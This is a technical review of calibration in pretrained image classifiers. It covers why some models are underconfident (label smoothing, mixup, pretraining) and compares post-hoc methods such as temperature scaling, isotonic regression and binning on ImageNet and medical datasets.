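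Small trends in calibration error can differ between studies even when the errors are similar in size. Vishniakov and colleagues found that the ECE of ConvNeXt rises from 0.025 to 0.031 between the base and the largest version, while Pinto and colleagues found that it falls from 0.029 to 0.024. Differences of less than 0.01 between image models are therefore hard to interpret.

The results also conflict on whether ViT or ConvNeXt is better calibrated. Hekler et al. and Pinto et al. found a lower ECE for ViT, while Vishniakov et al. found a lower ECE for ConvNeXt. The results differ because the ViT in Vishniakov et al. is DeiT3, which has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but with a different training recipe. DeiT3 is more accurate than the ViT-B/16 checkpoints in the table but has a higher ECE, and it is underconfident while they are overconfident.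 A claim that "ViT" or "transformers" are well calibrated should therefore specify the training recipe.

### Pretraining and accuracy as explanations

Hekler and colleagues' best-known comparison, between ConvNeXt and ViT, provides little evidence about the effect of pretraining, because both checkpoints were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The comparison with ResNet-50 and Swin-S3-B does set pretrained models against unpretrained ones, but the unpretrained networks also differ from the newer three in architecture and training recipe. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not separate these factors.

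A better test would compare two models that differ only in pretraining. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) did this in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers. They matched pairs of models with the same architecture and training regime apart from a single method, such as pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, improved ECE most, with a larger median benefit than pretraining. It often helped even when the teacher network was much worse calibrated.

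The same study casts doubt on a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Galil and colleagues found strong correlations between accuracy and ECE within model families, but the sign depended on the family. Larger and more accurate models had a higher ECE in DLA, a family of convolutional networks, but a lower ECE in XCiT, a family of transformers.

Hekler and colleagues inferred their trade-off from six models, and it can disappear with a different choice of checkpoints. Of the 13 models Pinto and colleagues tested, the largest ConvNeXt was the most accurate, with 86.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.024. With the same preprocessing, the largest BiT had 78.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094.

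### The direction and size of the error

Ao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on direction. They computed the signed gap separately for each ImageNet class and then averaged it over the underconfident classes and over the overconfident ones. ImageNet's classes have equal numbers of validation images, so these averages also yield an approximate signed gap for the whole model:

$$\text{signed gap} \approx s_{-}\,g_{-} + s_{+}\,g_{+}$$

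Here $s_{-}$ and $s_{+}$ are the shares of classes that are underconfident and overconfident, and $g_{-}$ and $g_{+}$ are the average gaps in the two groups. For Swin, the gap averaged −0.116 over the 85.8% of classes that were underconfident and +0.092 over the other 14.2%, which gives −0.086 overall.

| Model | Share of classes underconfident | Signed gap (calculated) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 48% | +0.018 | 0.022 |
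| DeiT | 80% | −0.064 | 0.064 |
| Swin | 86% | −0.086 | 0.087 |
| ConvMixer | 90% | −0.164 | 0.174 |

In each of the last three rows, the signed gap is nearly as large as the ECE, so almost all of these models' miscalibration is underconfidence. Swin, for example, had a mean confidence of about 76% and an accuracy of 84.4%.

Three older convolutional networks in the study, ResNet34, DenseNet121 and VGG16, were overconfident on ImageNet, with ECEs of 0.030 to 0.040. Several newer models had larger calibration errors than these networks but were underconfident.

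These results support part of Hekler and colleagues' conclusion. Ao and colleagues found BEiT and ConvNeXt underconfident two years earlier, though ConvNeXt only barely. But underconfidence does not follow Hekler and colleagues' division between older and newer models. Swin is in their older group, yet the version that Ao and colleagues tested was among the more underconfident models. EfficientNet, a convolutional network from 2019, was too, with an ECE of 0.145. Minderer and colleagues' underconfident family was also a version of EfficientNet. Ao and colleagues do not specify how much pretraining their checkpoints had, so we can't tell from their results whether pretraining contributes to underconfidence.

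The studies show that fine-tuning on ImageNet doesn't reliably make a large pretrained model overconfident. The original ViT models are close to calibrated, and slightly overconfident where the authors report a direction. ConvNeXt, BEiT and DeiT3 are underconfident, but how much is well established only for some checkpoints. Among the checkpoints above that are known to have been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, uncalibrated ECEs range from 0.014 to 0.094.

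Whether underconfidence is harmful depends on how people use the model. Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious predictions may be preferable in medicine. But Ao and colleagues point out that if a hospital refers every image below a fixed confidence to a specialist, an underconfident model creates unnecessary work by sending more correct predictions for review.

Minderer and colleagues tried to weigh calibration against accuracy in a similar setting. In their scenario, a user either accepts a prediction and receives a penalty if it is wrong, or abstains and receives a fixed penalty. They compared a large BiT with a small one. The large model's classification error was 0.08 lower and its ECE was 0.009 higher. It led to a lower total penalty when the user abstained on up to 70% of the images. The more accurate model usually had the lower total penalty even when its error was 0.03 lower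 and the other model's ECE was 0.03 lower.

This test probably understates how much calibration matters. It fixes the share of images on which the user abstains, so the outcome depends mainly on how the model ranks images by confidence. Lowering every confidence by the same factor would change neither the ranking nor the outcome. But a user who abstains whenever confidence is below 0.9 would then abstain on more images.

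Users can check the direction of the error on their own data. For a model with 86% accuracy, the signed gap measured on 1,000 labelled images has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a gap like Swin's −0.086 with near certainty. A gap of −0.025, the largest consistent with Vishniakov and colleagues' ECE for ConvNeXt-B, would take several thousand images to detect as reliably.

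## What makes some pretrained image models underconfident?

The training recipe is the best-supported explanation. Many recipes use soft labels, which assign some of the target probability to classes other than the true one. Controlled experiments show that soft labels lower a network's confidence, sometimes below its accuracy. The amount of pretraining data has no consistent effect on calibration, and both convolutional networks and transformers can be underconfident. Pretraining on images that closely resemble those in the task might also contribute, but the evidence comes from comparisons in which other factors also differed.

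### Amount of pretraining

Minderer and colleagues' comparison of BiT models provides little evidence that the amount of pretraining data causes underconfidence. The models' ECE after temperature scaling showed no consistent trend as the number of pretraining images rose from 1.3 million to 300 million. However, the models also differed in how long they were pretrained, so the effects of data amount and pretraining length could have cancelled each other out.

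Minderer and colleagues pretrained more BiT models to separate the effects of dataset size and training length. In one series, they used subsets of different sizes from the two larger datasets and kept the number of training steps constant. In another, they kept the data constant and varied the number of steps, giving each model its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then fine-tuned all the models on ImageNet.

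Dataset size had little consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In a BiT with 388 million parameters, longer pretraining lowered the classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. This small increase is uncertain, because the number of bins determines whether the more accurate BiT models appear better or worse calibrated.

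Temperature scaling also hides any effect of pretraining on average confidence, which is what matters for underconfidence. Pinto and colleagues provide uncalibrated results for three models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k:

| Model | ImageNet only: accuracy / ECE | ImageNet-21k first: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% / 0.033 | 85.5% / 0.029 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.2% / 0.039 | 86.3% / 0.023 |
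| Swin-B | 83.1% / 0.051 | 84.8% / 0.085 |

Pretraining made all three models more accurate, but it lowered the ECE of the ConvNeXt models and raised that of Swin-B. Ao and colleagues found that a Swin model of similar accuracy was strongly underconfident, so pretraining may have made Swin-B more underconfident. If so, the effect doesn't extend to ConvNeXt. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, since developers often use different settings for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

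### Architecture

Minderer and colleagues found that neither size nor pretraining explained why ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT after temperature scaling, so they considered architecture. Unlike BiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer don't use convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. They therefore speculated that a network's built-in assumptions about space affect its calibration. But this argument doesn't account for the differences in training settings between the model families.

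Results from newer convolutional networks weaken the argument further. ConvNeXt-B was better calibrated than DeiT3-B, a transformer with the same accuracy and pretraining data. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the age of the convolutional networks that Minderer and colleagues tested, most of which were based on ResNet.

Pinto and colleagues made a broader comparison of 13 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With the image preprocessing recommended for each model, ECE ranged from 0.012 to 0.063 for the nine convolutional networks and from 0.014 to 0.085 for the four transformers. Whether a network uses convolutions is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration.

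Architecture doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident either. Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and ViT were slightly underconfident after supervised training on ImageNet, but overconfident when trained on image-text pairs, as in CLIP. They concluded that training data and objectives could matter more than architecture. ViT-B/16 is overconfident and DeiT3-B is slightly underconfident, even though they share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, which suggests that the difference comes from the training recipe.

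### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

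With hard labels, which give the true class a target of 1, a network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits, and this makes it overconfident. With smoothed labels, the loss on an example is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$, and larger margins raise it. A network that fits these targets has a confidence of about 0.90 even on images it nearly always classifies correctly.

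A short calculation shows how much underconfidence to expect. Suppose a network would be perfectly calibrated with hard labels, and that it fits smoothed labels equally well on new images. An answer that is right with probability $q$ then gets a confidence of $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/K$. Averaged over the test set, this gives

$$\text{signed gap} = -\varepsilon\left(\text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

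For a model with 86% accuracy on ImageNet and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected gap is −0.086. Overfitting raises confidence, so the gap should usually be closer to zero in practice.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They spread $\varepsilon$ over the wrong classes only, and for this setup the same calculation predicts gaps of −0.095 on CIFAR-10 and −0.079 on CIFAR-100. The measured ECEs were 0.089 and 0.066. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfident bins cannot add more to it than the error rate, which was 4.5% on CIFAR-10. At least 0.044 of the 0.089 must therefore come from underconfidence.

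Some of the ImageNet results also come close to the formula. For the ConvNeXt-B that Hekler and colleagues tested, it predicts a gap of −0.086, and the ECE was 0.094. For Pinto and colleagues' Swin-B, it predicts −0.085, and the ECE was 0.085. One would expect this if both models had been trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and were otherwise close to calibrated. But Hekler and colleagues report only the pretraining data of their ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA checkpoints, not whether they were trained with label smoothing.

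Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can't be the only influence on confidence. It would produce a signed gap of about −0.08 in an otherwise calibrated network, but ConvMixer, the most underconfident model in Ao and colleagues' study, had a gap of about −0.16. Pinto and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, in contrast, had an ECE of only 0.029.

Experiments that vary only the labels provide more direct evidence that label smoothing reduces confidence. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. More smoothing made the network less confident, and ResNets behaved similarly. This fits their comparison of published models, in which EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident family and the only one trained with label smoothing. On blurred and otherwise corrupted images, smoothing lowered ECE before temperature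 scaling because it offset the overconfidence that corruption causes. After temperature scaling, however, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They therefore recommend training with hard labels and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

Ao and colleagues found that label smoothing can make an overconfident network underconfident by a similar amount. A 50-layer ResNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, was overconfident with hard labels (ECE 0.038) and underconfident with label smoothing (ECE 0.031). Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, had almost the same effect. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the network's overconfidence without reversing it, so the outcome also depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been.

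### Mixup and combinations of methods

Mixup is another source of soft labels. It blends random pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

For example, if $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a cat and a dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, and a larger $\alpha$ makes more even blends more common. The dominant image has an average weight of 0.84 when $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.75 when $\alpha = 1$.

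Thulasidasan and colleagues compared several settings on the same ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1% / 0.023 | 78.3% / 0.049 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95.5% / 0.089 | 79.1% / 0.066 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% / 0.019 | 79.6% / 0.035 |
| Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.0% / 0.100 | 79.5% / 0.091 |

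Moderate mixup improved both accuracy and calibration. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was almost as high, but the networks became underconfident and their ECE was well above that of networks trained with hard labels. Developers who tune training recipes for accuracy alone could therefore produce underconfident models unintentionally.

Mixup also gives a network more varied images, which could by itself reduce overconfidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by blending the images but giving each blend the hard label of its dominant image. The calibration benefit disappeared, so in this experiment varied images were not enough without soft labels. This qualifies the argument from the calibration generalization gap, which implies that a network that rarely sees the same example twice should be well calibrated.

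Rao, Lee and Aalami (2023), in *Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration*, found a similar but less regular pattern in medical images. They compared CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels, with CutOut, which blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged. On photographs of skin lesions, CutMix lowered the ECE of a 101-layer ResNet from 0.168 to 0.097, while CutOut raised it to 0.197. Both methods lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet, but CutMix lowered it more. The validation set had only about 660 images, so small differences in ECE are unreliable.

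Underconfidence can accumulate when developers combine methods. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. If one network gives 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", the average gives neither class more than 0.5. This improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident, but worsens it when they are already underconfident.

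Wen and colleagues trained three kinds of ensemble with mixup ($\alpha = 1$) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup made every ensemble more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a single network trained with mixup was underconfident, and an ensemble of such networks was more so. Label smoothing also harmed the ensembles' calibration, particularly at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and above.

To fix this, Wen and colleagues checked after every epoch which classes the model was underconfident on, and applied mixup only to the others. In one kind of ensemble, this reduced ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points across the ensembles. The problem was much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary mixup raised an ensemble's ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021 and the selective version lowered it to 0.015. The CIFAR results are therefore better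 evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is in large models.

### Similarity between the pretraining data and the task

ImageNet-21k contains the same kind of photographs as the standard ImageNet, so models pretrained on it already know much of what fine-tuning would teach them. Hekler and colleagues tested whether their ImageNet findings hold when the task is less familiar. They fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets:

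| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children, for pneumonia | 5,586 | 2 |
| Close-up images of skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

All four models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues gave each one a new output layer and trained only that layer for several epochs. They then trained the whole network, using smaller learning rates for the early layers to preserve general visual features. They chose the training settings based on accuracy.

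The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. On ImageNet, however, ConvNeXt was clearly worse calibrated than ViT. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they detect patterns at several scales, transfer learned edge and texture features, and focus on local detail, but they did not test these explanations separately. The breast dataset is also too small for fine comparisons, since its test set is only part of the 780 images. In addition, ECE estimates are biased upward in a way that tends to favour the more accurate networks.

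Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including noise, blur and black corners. ECE rose along with classification error in all four models. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt's and BEiT's ECE had fallen as error rose, because corruption reduced their initial underconfidence. The lack of a similar fall on the skin images suggests that the two models were no longer strongly underconfident after medical fine-tuning. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption, while BEiT's ECE rose the least.

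Hekler and colleagues conclude that the pattern on ImageNet comes from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar data, and not from architecture. The architectures were the same on ImageNet and the medical datasets, but other things changed besides how similar the data was to the pretraining data. The ImageNet checkpoints had each been fine-tuned with their developers' own recipe, whereas Hekler and colleagues used one procedure for all the models on the medical datasets. If the original recipes included soft labels and the new procedure did not, that difference alone could have made the underconfidence disappear. The number of classes and the amount of fine-tuning data also changed.

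They acknowledge that architecture, the scale and diversity of the pretraining data, and augmentation and regularization during training could all contribute and may interact. Separating these factors would require large-scale training that was beyond the scope of their study.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A conclusive experiment would vary each factor while keeping the others fixed. Researchers could take a ConvNeXt and a ViT of equal size and prepare three versions of each: one without pretraining, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and one pretrained on an equally large collection of medical images. They would then fine-tune each version separately with hard labels, label smoothing and mixup, on both ImageNet and a medical dataset. They would repeat each of the 36 combinations with several random seeds.

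The main outcome should be the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, before temperature scaling. If soft labels are the main cause of underconfidence, they should make the gap more negative in both architectures and on both tasks. If the main cause is similarity between the pretraining images and the task, models fine-tuned with hard labels should also be underconfident, but mainly when that similarity is high.

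A version of this experiment without new pretraining would need much less compute. Researchers could fine-tune one public ConvNeXt checkpoint on ImageNet twice, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and otherwise identical settings. The formula predicts that the signed gaps will differ by nearly 0.09, which would be easy to detect with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Soft labels used in pretraining might still affect both versions, so a small difference would not fully rule out the training recipe as a cause of underconfidence.

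The full experiment could also show whether pretraining and soft labels interact. Networks trained on small datasets tend to be overconfident, so soft labels can improve their calibration. If large-scale pretraining removes most of that overconfidence, the same soft labels would make the network underconfident. This could explain why some pretrained models are underconfident by 0.08 or more, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with label smoothing had an ECE of just 0.018 (Thulasidasan et al., cited in Wen et al.).

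## Which post-hoc method suits a pretrained image classifier?

Temperature scaling is usually the best method to try first. It removes most of the miscalibration of many pretrained image classifiers when the test data resemble the calibration set, and a few hundred labelled images are often enough to fit it. More flexible methods can do better when a model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, but they need more data and some of them reduce accuracy. All these methods become less reliable when the test data differ from the calibration set.

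### How temperature scaling finds T

Fitting is easier to follow with $\alpha = 1/T$, the number that multiplies the logits. The NLL on a calibration set of $n$ images is then

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\alpha z_{ik}} - \alpha z_{i,y_i}\Bigr]$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $i$ and $y_i$ is the true class. This function is convex, so it has no misleading local minima. Its slope is zero when

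$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}(\alpha)\,z_{ik}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the model's rescaled probabilities were correct. In an underconfident model, the left side is larger at $\alpha = 1$, so the fit raises $\alpha$, which lowers $T$ below 1. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) find the solution by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

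Temperature scaling suits a model that is underconfident throughout, because dividing by a $T$ below 1 stretches the differences between logits by the same factor on every image. Soft labels compress those differences on every image, so stretching them corrects most of the underconfidence. The correction is inexact because all images share one $T$, but different confidences need different values. In a two-class task, label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ turns true probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 into confidences of 0.94 and 0.68. Restoring 0.99 takes a $T$ of 0.60, and restoring 0.70 takes 0.89.

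A single temperature works much less well when a model is overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others. Suppose a two-class model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 88% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.60 and is right on 67%. Its ECE is 0.07 and its signed gap is zero. The best $T$ is about 1.38, which lowers the two confidences to 0.89 and 0.57. This nearly corrects the first group but makes the second more underconfident, so ECE falls only to 0.055.

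### More flexible methods

Ensemble temperature scaling (ETS) mixes three sets of probabilities:

$$p^{\mathrm{ETS}}_k = w_1\,p_k(T) + w_2\,p_k + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The first term contains the temperature-scaled probabilities, the second contains the original ones, and the third gives every class the same probability. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the method has three free parameters, including $T$. All three terms keep the classes in the same order or leave them tied, so the predicted class does not change. The uniform term can only lower high confidences, which helps an overconfident model but does little for an underconfident one.

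Isotonic regression replaces the model's probabilities with observed frequencies, adjusted so that a higher original probability never gets a lower new one. Suppose predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 came true 65%, 60% and 85% of the time, in groups of equal size. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges those groups and assigns 0.625 to both. The method can correct overconfidence in one range and underconfidence in another. The accuracy-preserving version fits one strictly increasing function to the probabilities of all classes together, so the model's top class doesn't change.

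Spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The version that Hekler and colleagues used sorts the calibration images by confidence and computes $h(t)$, the share of all images that are both in the least confident fraction $t$ and correctly classified. This running total is fairly smooth, even though individual outcomes are noisy. The slope of the curve fitted to $h$ gives the accuracy at each confidence level. For example, if $h$ rises from 0.500 to 0.585 between $t = 0.7$ and $t = 0.8$, the accuracy in that range is 85%.

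Vector scaling gives every class its own multiplier and offset, so it can correct a model's bias towards some classes. With many classes, users often apply isotonic regression or histogram binning (which replaces scores with the observed frequencies within bins) to each class separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1. This one-versus-rest approach can change the predicted class.

| Method | Fitted values with 1,000 classes | What it can correct | Changes the predicted class? |
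|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Logits that are all too large or too small | No |
| ETS | 3 | The same, plus excessive confidence at the top of the range | No |
| Accuracy-preserving isotonic regression | One step function | Errors that vary with confidence | No |
| Spline calibration of the top class | One smooth curve | Errors that vary with confidence | No |
| Vector scaling | 2,000 | Errors that differ between classes | Possibly |
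| Histogram binning, ten bins per class | 10,000 | Errors that vary with class and confidence | Possibly |

### Results on ImageNet and on medical images

Hekler and colleagues compared temperature scaling, ETS, accuracy-preserving isotonic regression and spline calibration on their six ImageNet classifiers. The calibration set had 5,000 images.

Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated than ViT. ETS added little for the newer models, as one would expect if they did not need its uniform term. Isotonic regression and splines both gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling or ETS on all six classifiers.

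Temperature scaling and ETS barely changed Swin's calibration. Hekler and colleagues suspect that something in its architecture limits recalibration. But the two-group example above shows that the effect can be this small just because a model is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. Isotonic regression and splines worked better, which is consistent with that explanation.

The ranking changed on the four medical datasets, where temperature scaling and ETS were the most reliable methods. Recalibration helped about as much on the skin images as on ImageNet, but less on the breast, chest and retinal images. A small calibration set could plausibly explain the smaller improvement on the breast dataset, but not on the retinal dataset, which is the largest of the four. Hekler and colleagues suggest that sophisticated methods developed on natural images may not carry over to medical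 ones.

CalArena includes the outputs of these medical models and gives a slightly different picture for two-class tasks. Its 13 two-class vision experiments cover breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and a version of CIFAR-10 that separates animals from machines. The method that won most often was Platt scaling, which adds one parameter to temperature scaling:

$$p' = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

Here $z$ is the logit of the positive class, and $\sigma$ is the two-class form of softmax. The offset $\beta$ lets the method raise the probability of one class and lower that of the other on every image. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.034 on average and temperature scaling by 0.028. With only three datasets, the size of that advantage is uncertain, but a second parameter is a small drawback in a medical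 test that systematically favours one diagnosis.

### Recalibration that lowers ECE but damages predictions

Many comparisons of post-hoc methods rank them by ECE, which a method can lower by discarding information. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by how much they lower a proper scoring rule, mainly the Brier score. Recalibration cannot improve a model's ability to tell cases apart, so a better expected score must come from better calibration, and blurring useful distinctions counts against the method.

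They applied this test to eight ImageNet classifiers, using outputs published by Hekler and colleagues and in an earlier study. The table lists average improvements, where negative numbers mean a deterioration.

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0 |
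| Vector scaling | 0.000 | −0.029 | 0.026 | −0.1 |
| Isotonic regression per class | −0.015 | −4.6 | 0.008 | −1.0 |
| Binning per class, equal width | −0.046 | −5.5 | 0.004 | −2.6 |
| Binning per class, equal mass | −0.651 | −3.1 | 0.028 | −73.7 |

Equal-mass binning improved ECE nearly as much as temperature scaling did, but it made the classifiers wrong on most images. With 1,000 classes and ten bins per class, the top bin for "goldfish" contains a tenth of all calibration images, but only a thousandth of the images show goldfish. Even if all of them are in that bin, the observed frequency is 1%. Each image falls into the top bin of about 100 classes on average, and the method gives these classes nearly equal probabilities, so the model's original ranking of them is lost.

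Isotonic regression per class did less harm but still lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Its NLL was very poor, probably because it can assign the true class a probability at or near zero. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression worked well, but they used the accuracy-preserving version, which has a single function for all classes, so the results don't conflict. Berta and colleagues did not test that version or either kind of spline on ImageNet. The evidence that accuracy-preserving isotonic regression and splines outperform temperature scaling on ImageNet therefore comes only from Hekler and colleagues' six models.

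The choice between ETS and temperature scaling matters little. ETS had the best Brier score in nearly every ImageNet experiment, but its average lead over temperature scaling was only 0.001, and it did worse on NLL.

Flexible methods are more likely to work well when there are fewer classes. Berta and colleagues ran 20 more vision experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-100, bird photographs, skin lesions and retinal scans. Structured matrix scaling, which penalises large deviations according to the number of classes and calibration images, performed best. It lowered the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling, and raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The difference in ECE was small (0.089 against 0.086). Without the penalties, matrix scaling raised the Brier score by 0.105. Many of the networks in this set are older task-specific ones, so these results are weaker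 evidence about pretrained models than the ImageNet comparison is.

### How much calibration data each method needs

The difference in data needs is easiest to see in a two-class model that has the same confidence on every image. Temperature scaling sets that confidence to the model's accuracy on the calibration set, so the only remaining error is the sampling error in that accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 0.02 with 400 calibration images and 0.006 with 5,000.

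Histogram binning with 15 equal-mass bins estimates each bin's accuracy from a fifteenth of the data. In a bin where the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 0.077 with 400 images and 0.022 with 5,000. Binning on 400 images would probably worsen the calibration of a ViT with an ECE of 0.038. Isotonic regression and splines lie between these extremes because they share information between neighbouring confidence levels.

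Methods that treat each class separately need far more calibration data than temperature scaling. Vector scaling fits two parameters per class, but a calibration set of 5,000 ImageNet images has only about five images per class. In Berta and colleagues' ImageNet results, vector scaling improved ECE but worsened NLL. Structured vector scaling, which penalizes the same parameters, performed almost the same as temperature scaling. The penalties probably kept the class-specific corrections close to zero when the data could not support them.

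In practice, researchers fit $T$ on small samples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, held out just 400 validation images. When even that many labels are unavailable, cross-validation is an alternative. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) describes a procedure for classifiers trained on the outputs of frozen encoders. It splits the training examples into five parts, trains on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. The procedure then fits $T$ to these predictions and retrains the classifier on all the examples. This takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a large network, which must be fine-tuned once for each of the five splits.

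### Check the direction of the error first

Remedies for overconfidence, such as label smoothing, focal loss, penalties on confident predictions and temperatures fixed above 1, normally make an underconfident model worse.

Small changes in temperature can change confidence a lot when there are many classes. If the top class's logit is 9.1 above those of 999 other classes, which are all equal, the model's confidence is 0.90. A temperature of 0.88 raises it to 0.97, while a temperature of 1.1 lowers it to 0.80. Real classifiers usually concentrate the remaining probability on a few similar classes, which makes the effect smaller, but copying a temperature of 1.1 from another model could still make calibration worse. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found such sensitivity in zero-shot CLIP, whose ECE on CIFAR images improved near a temperature of 0.5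 and rose quickly at higher ones.

The first step should be to compute the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) on the calibration set. A clearly negative gap rules out any method that only lowers confidence. If the gap and ECE are the same size, every bin errs in the same direction, and a single temperature is likely to remove most of the error. If the gap is much smaller than ECE, errors in opposite directions are cancelling out, and isotonic regression or splines are worth trying. This comparison needs a few thousand images, because chance inflates ECE in small samples. Testing on labelled images not used for fitting then shows whether the method helped.

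Training a model to be less confident can also interfere with later recalibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that some training-time calibration methods calibrate worse when combined with post-hoc ones. This may be because such training makes confident correct answers look more like uncertain ones, and rescaling cannot restore the difference.

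For the same reason, ECE before recalibration is a poor guide to which model to choose. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ranked thousands of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by ECE before and after temperature scaling and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. They report similar results for 11 vision transformers that they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. Part of this may be noise, because the errors left after scaling were small enough that ECE roughly doubled when computed with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500. Either way, it is better to recalibrate the candidate models before comparing them, and to use NLL or the Brier score as well as ECE.

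### Linear probes on frozen encoders

In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux and colleagues (2024) report ImageNet results for linear probes on eight encoders, including CLIP and four sizes of DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels. ECE ranged from 0.022 to 0.037, and a temperature of 1.1 lowered it for all eight, to a range of 0.014 to 0.022. The probes were therefore slightly overconfident, unlike the fine-tuned ConvNeXt. Fillioux and colleagues had no separate validation set and picked 1.1 from 14 candidate values, so a properly fitted temperature might do better.

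Training the probe with a different loss could in principle correct errors that a temperature can't. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compared such losses in 15 combinations of dataset and model. No loss was best everywhere, and the results depended on the encoder:

- DINOv2 left little to gain beyond temperature scaling.
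- CLIP features sometimes gained from a direct penalty on the difference between confidence and accuracy.
- Convolutional networks trained on the same kind of images as the task did best with losses that reweight examples according to the model's confidence or its margin between classes.

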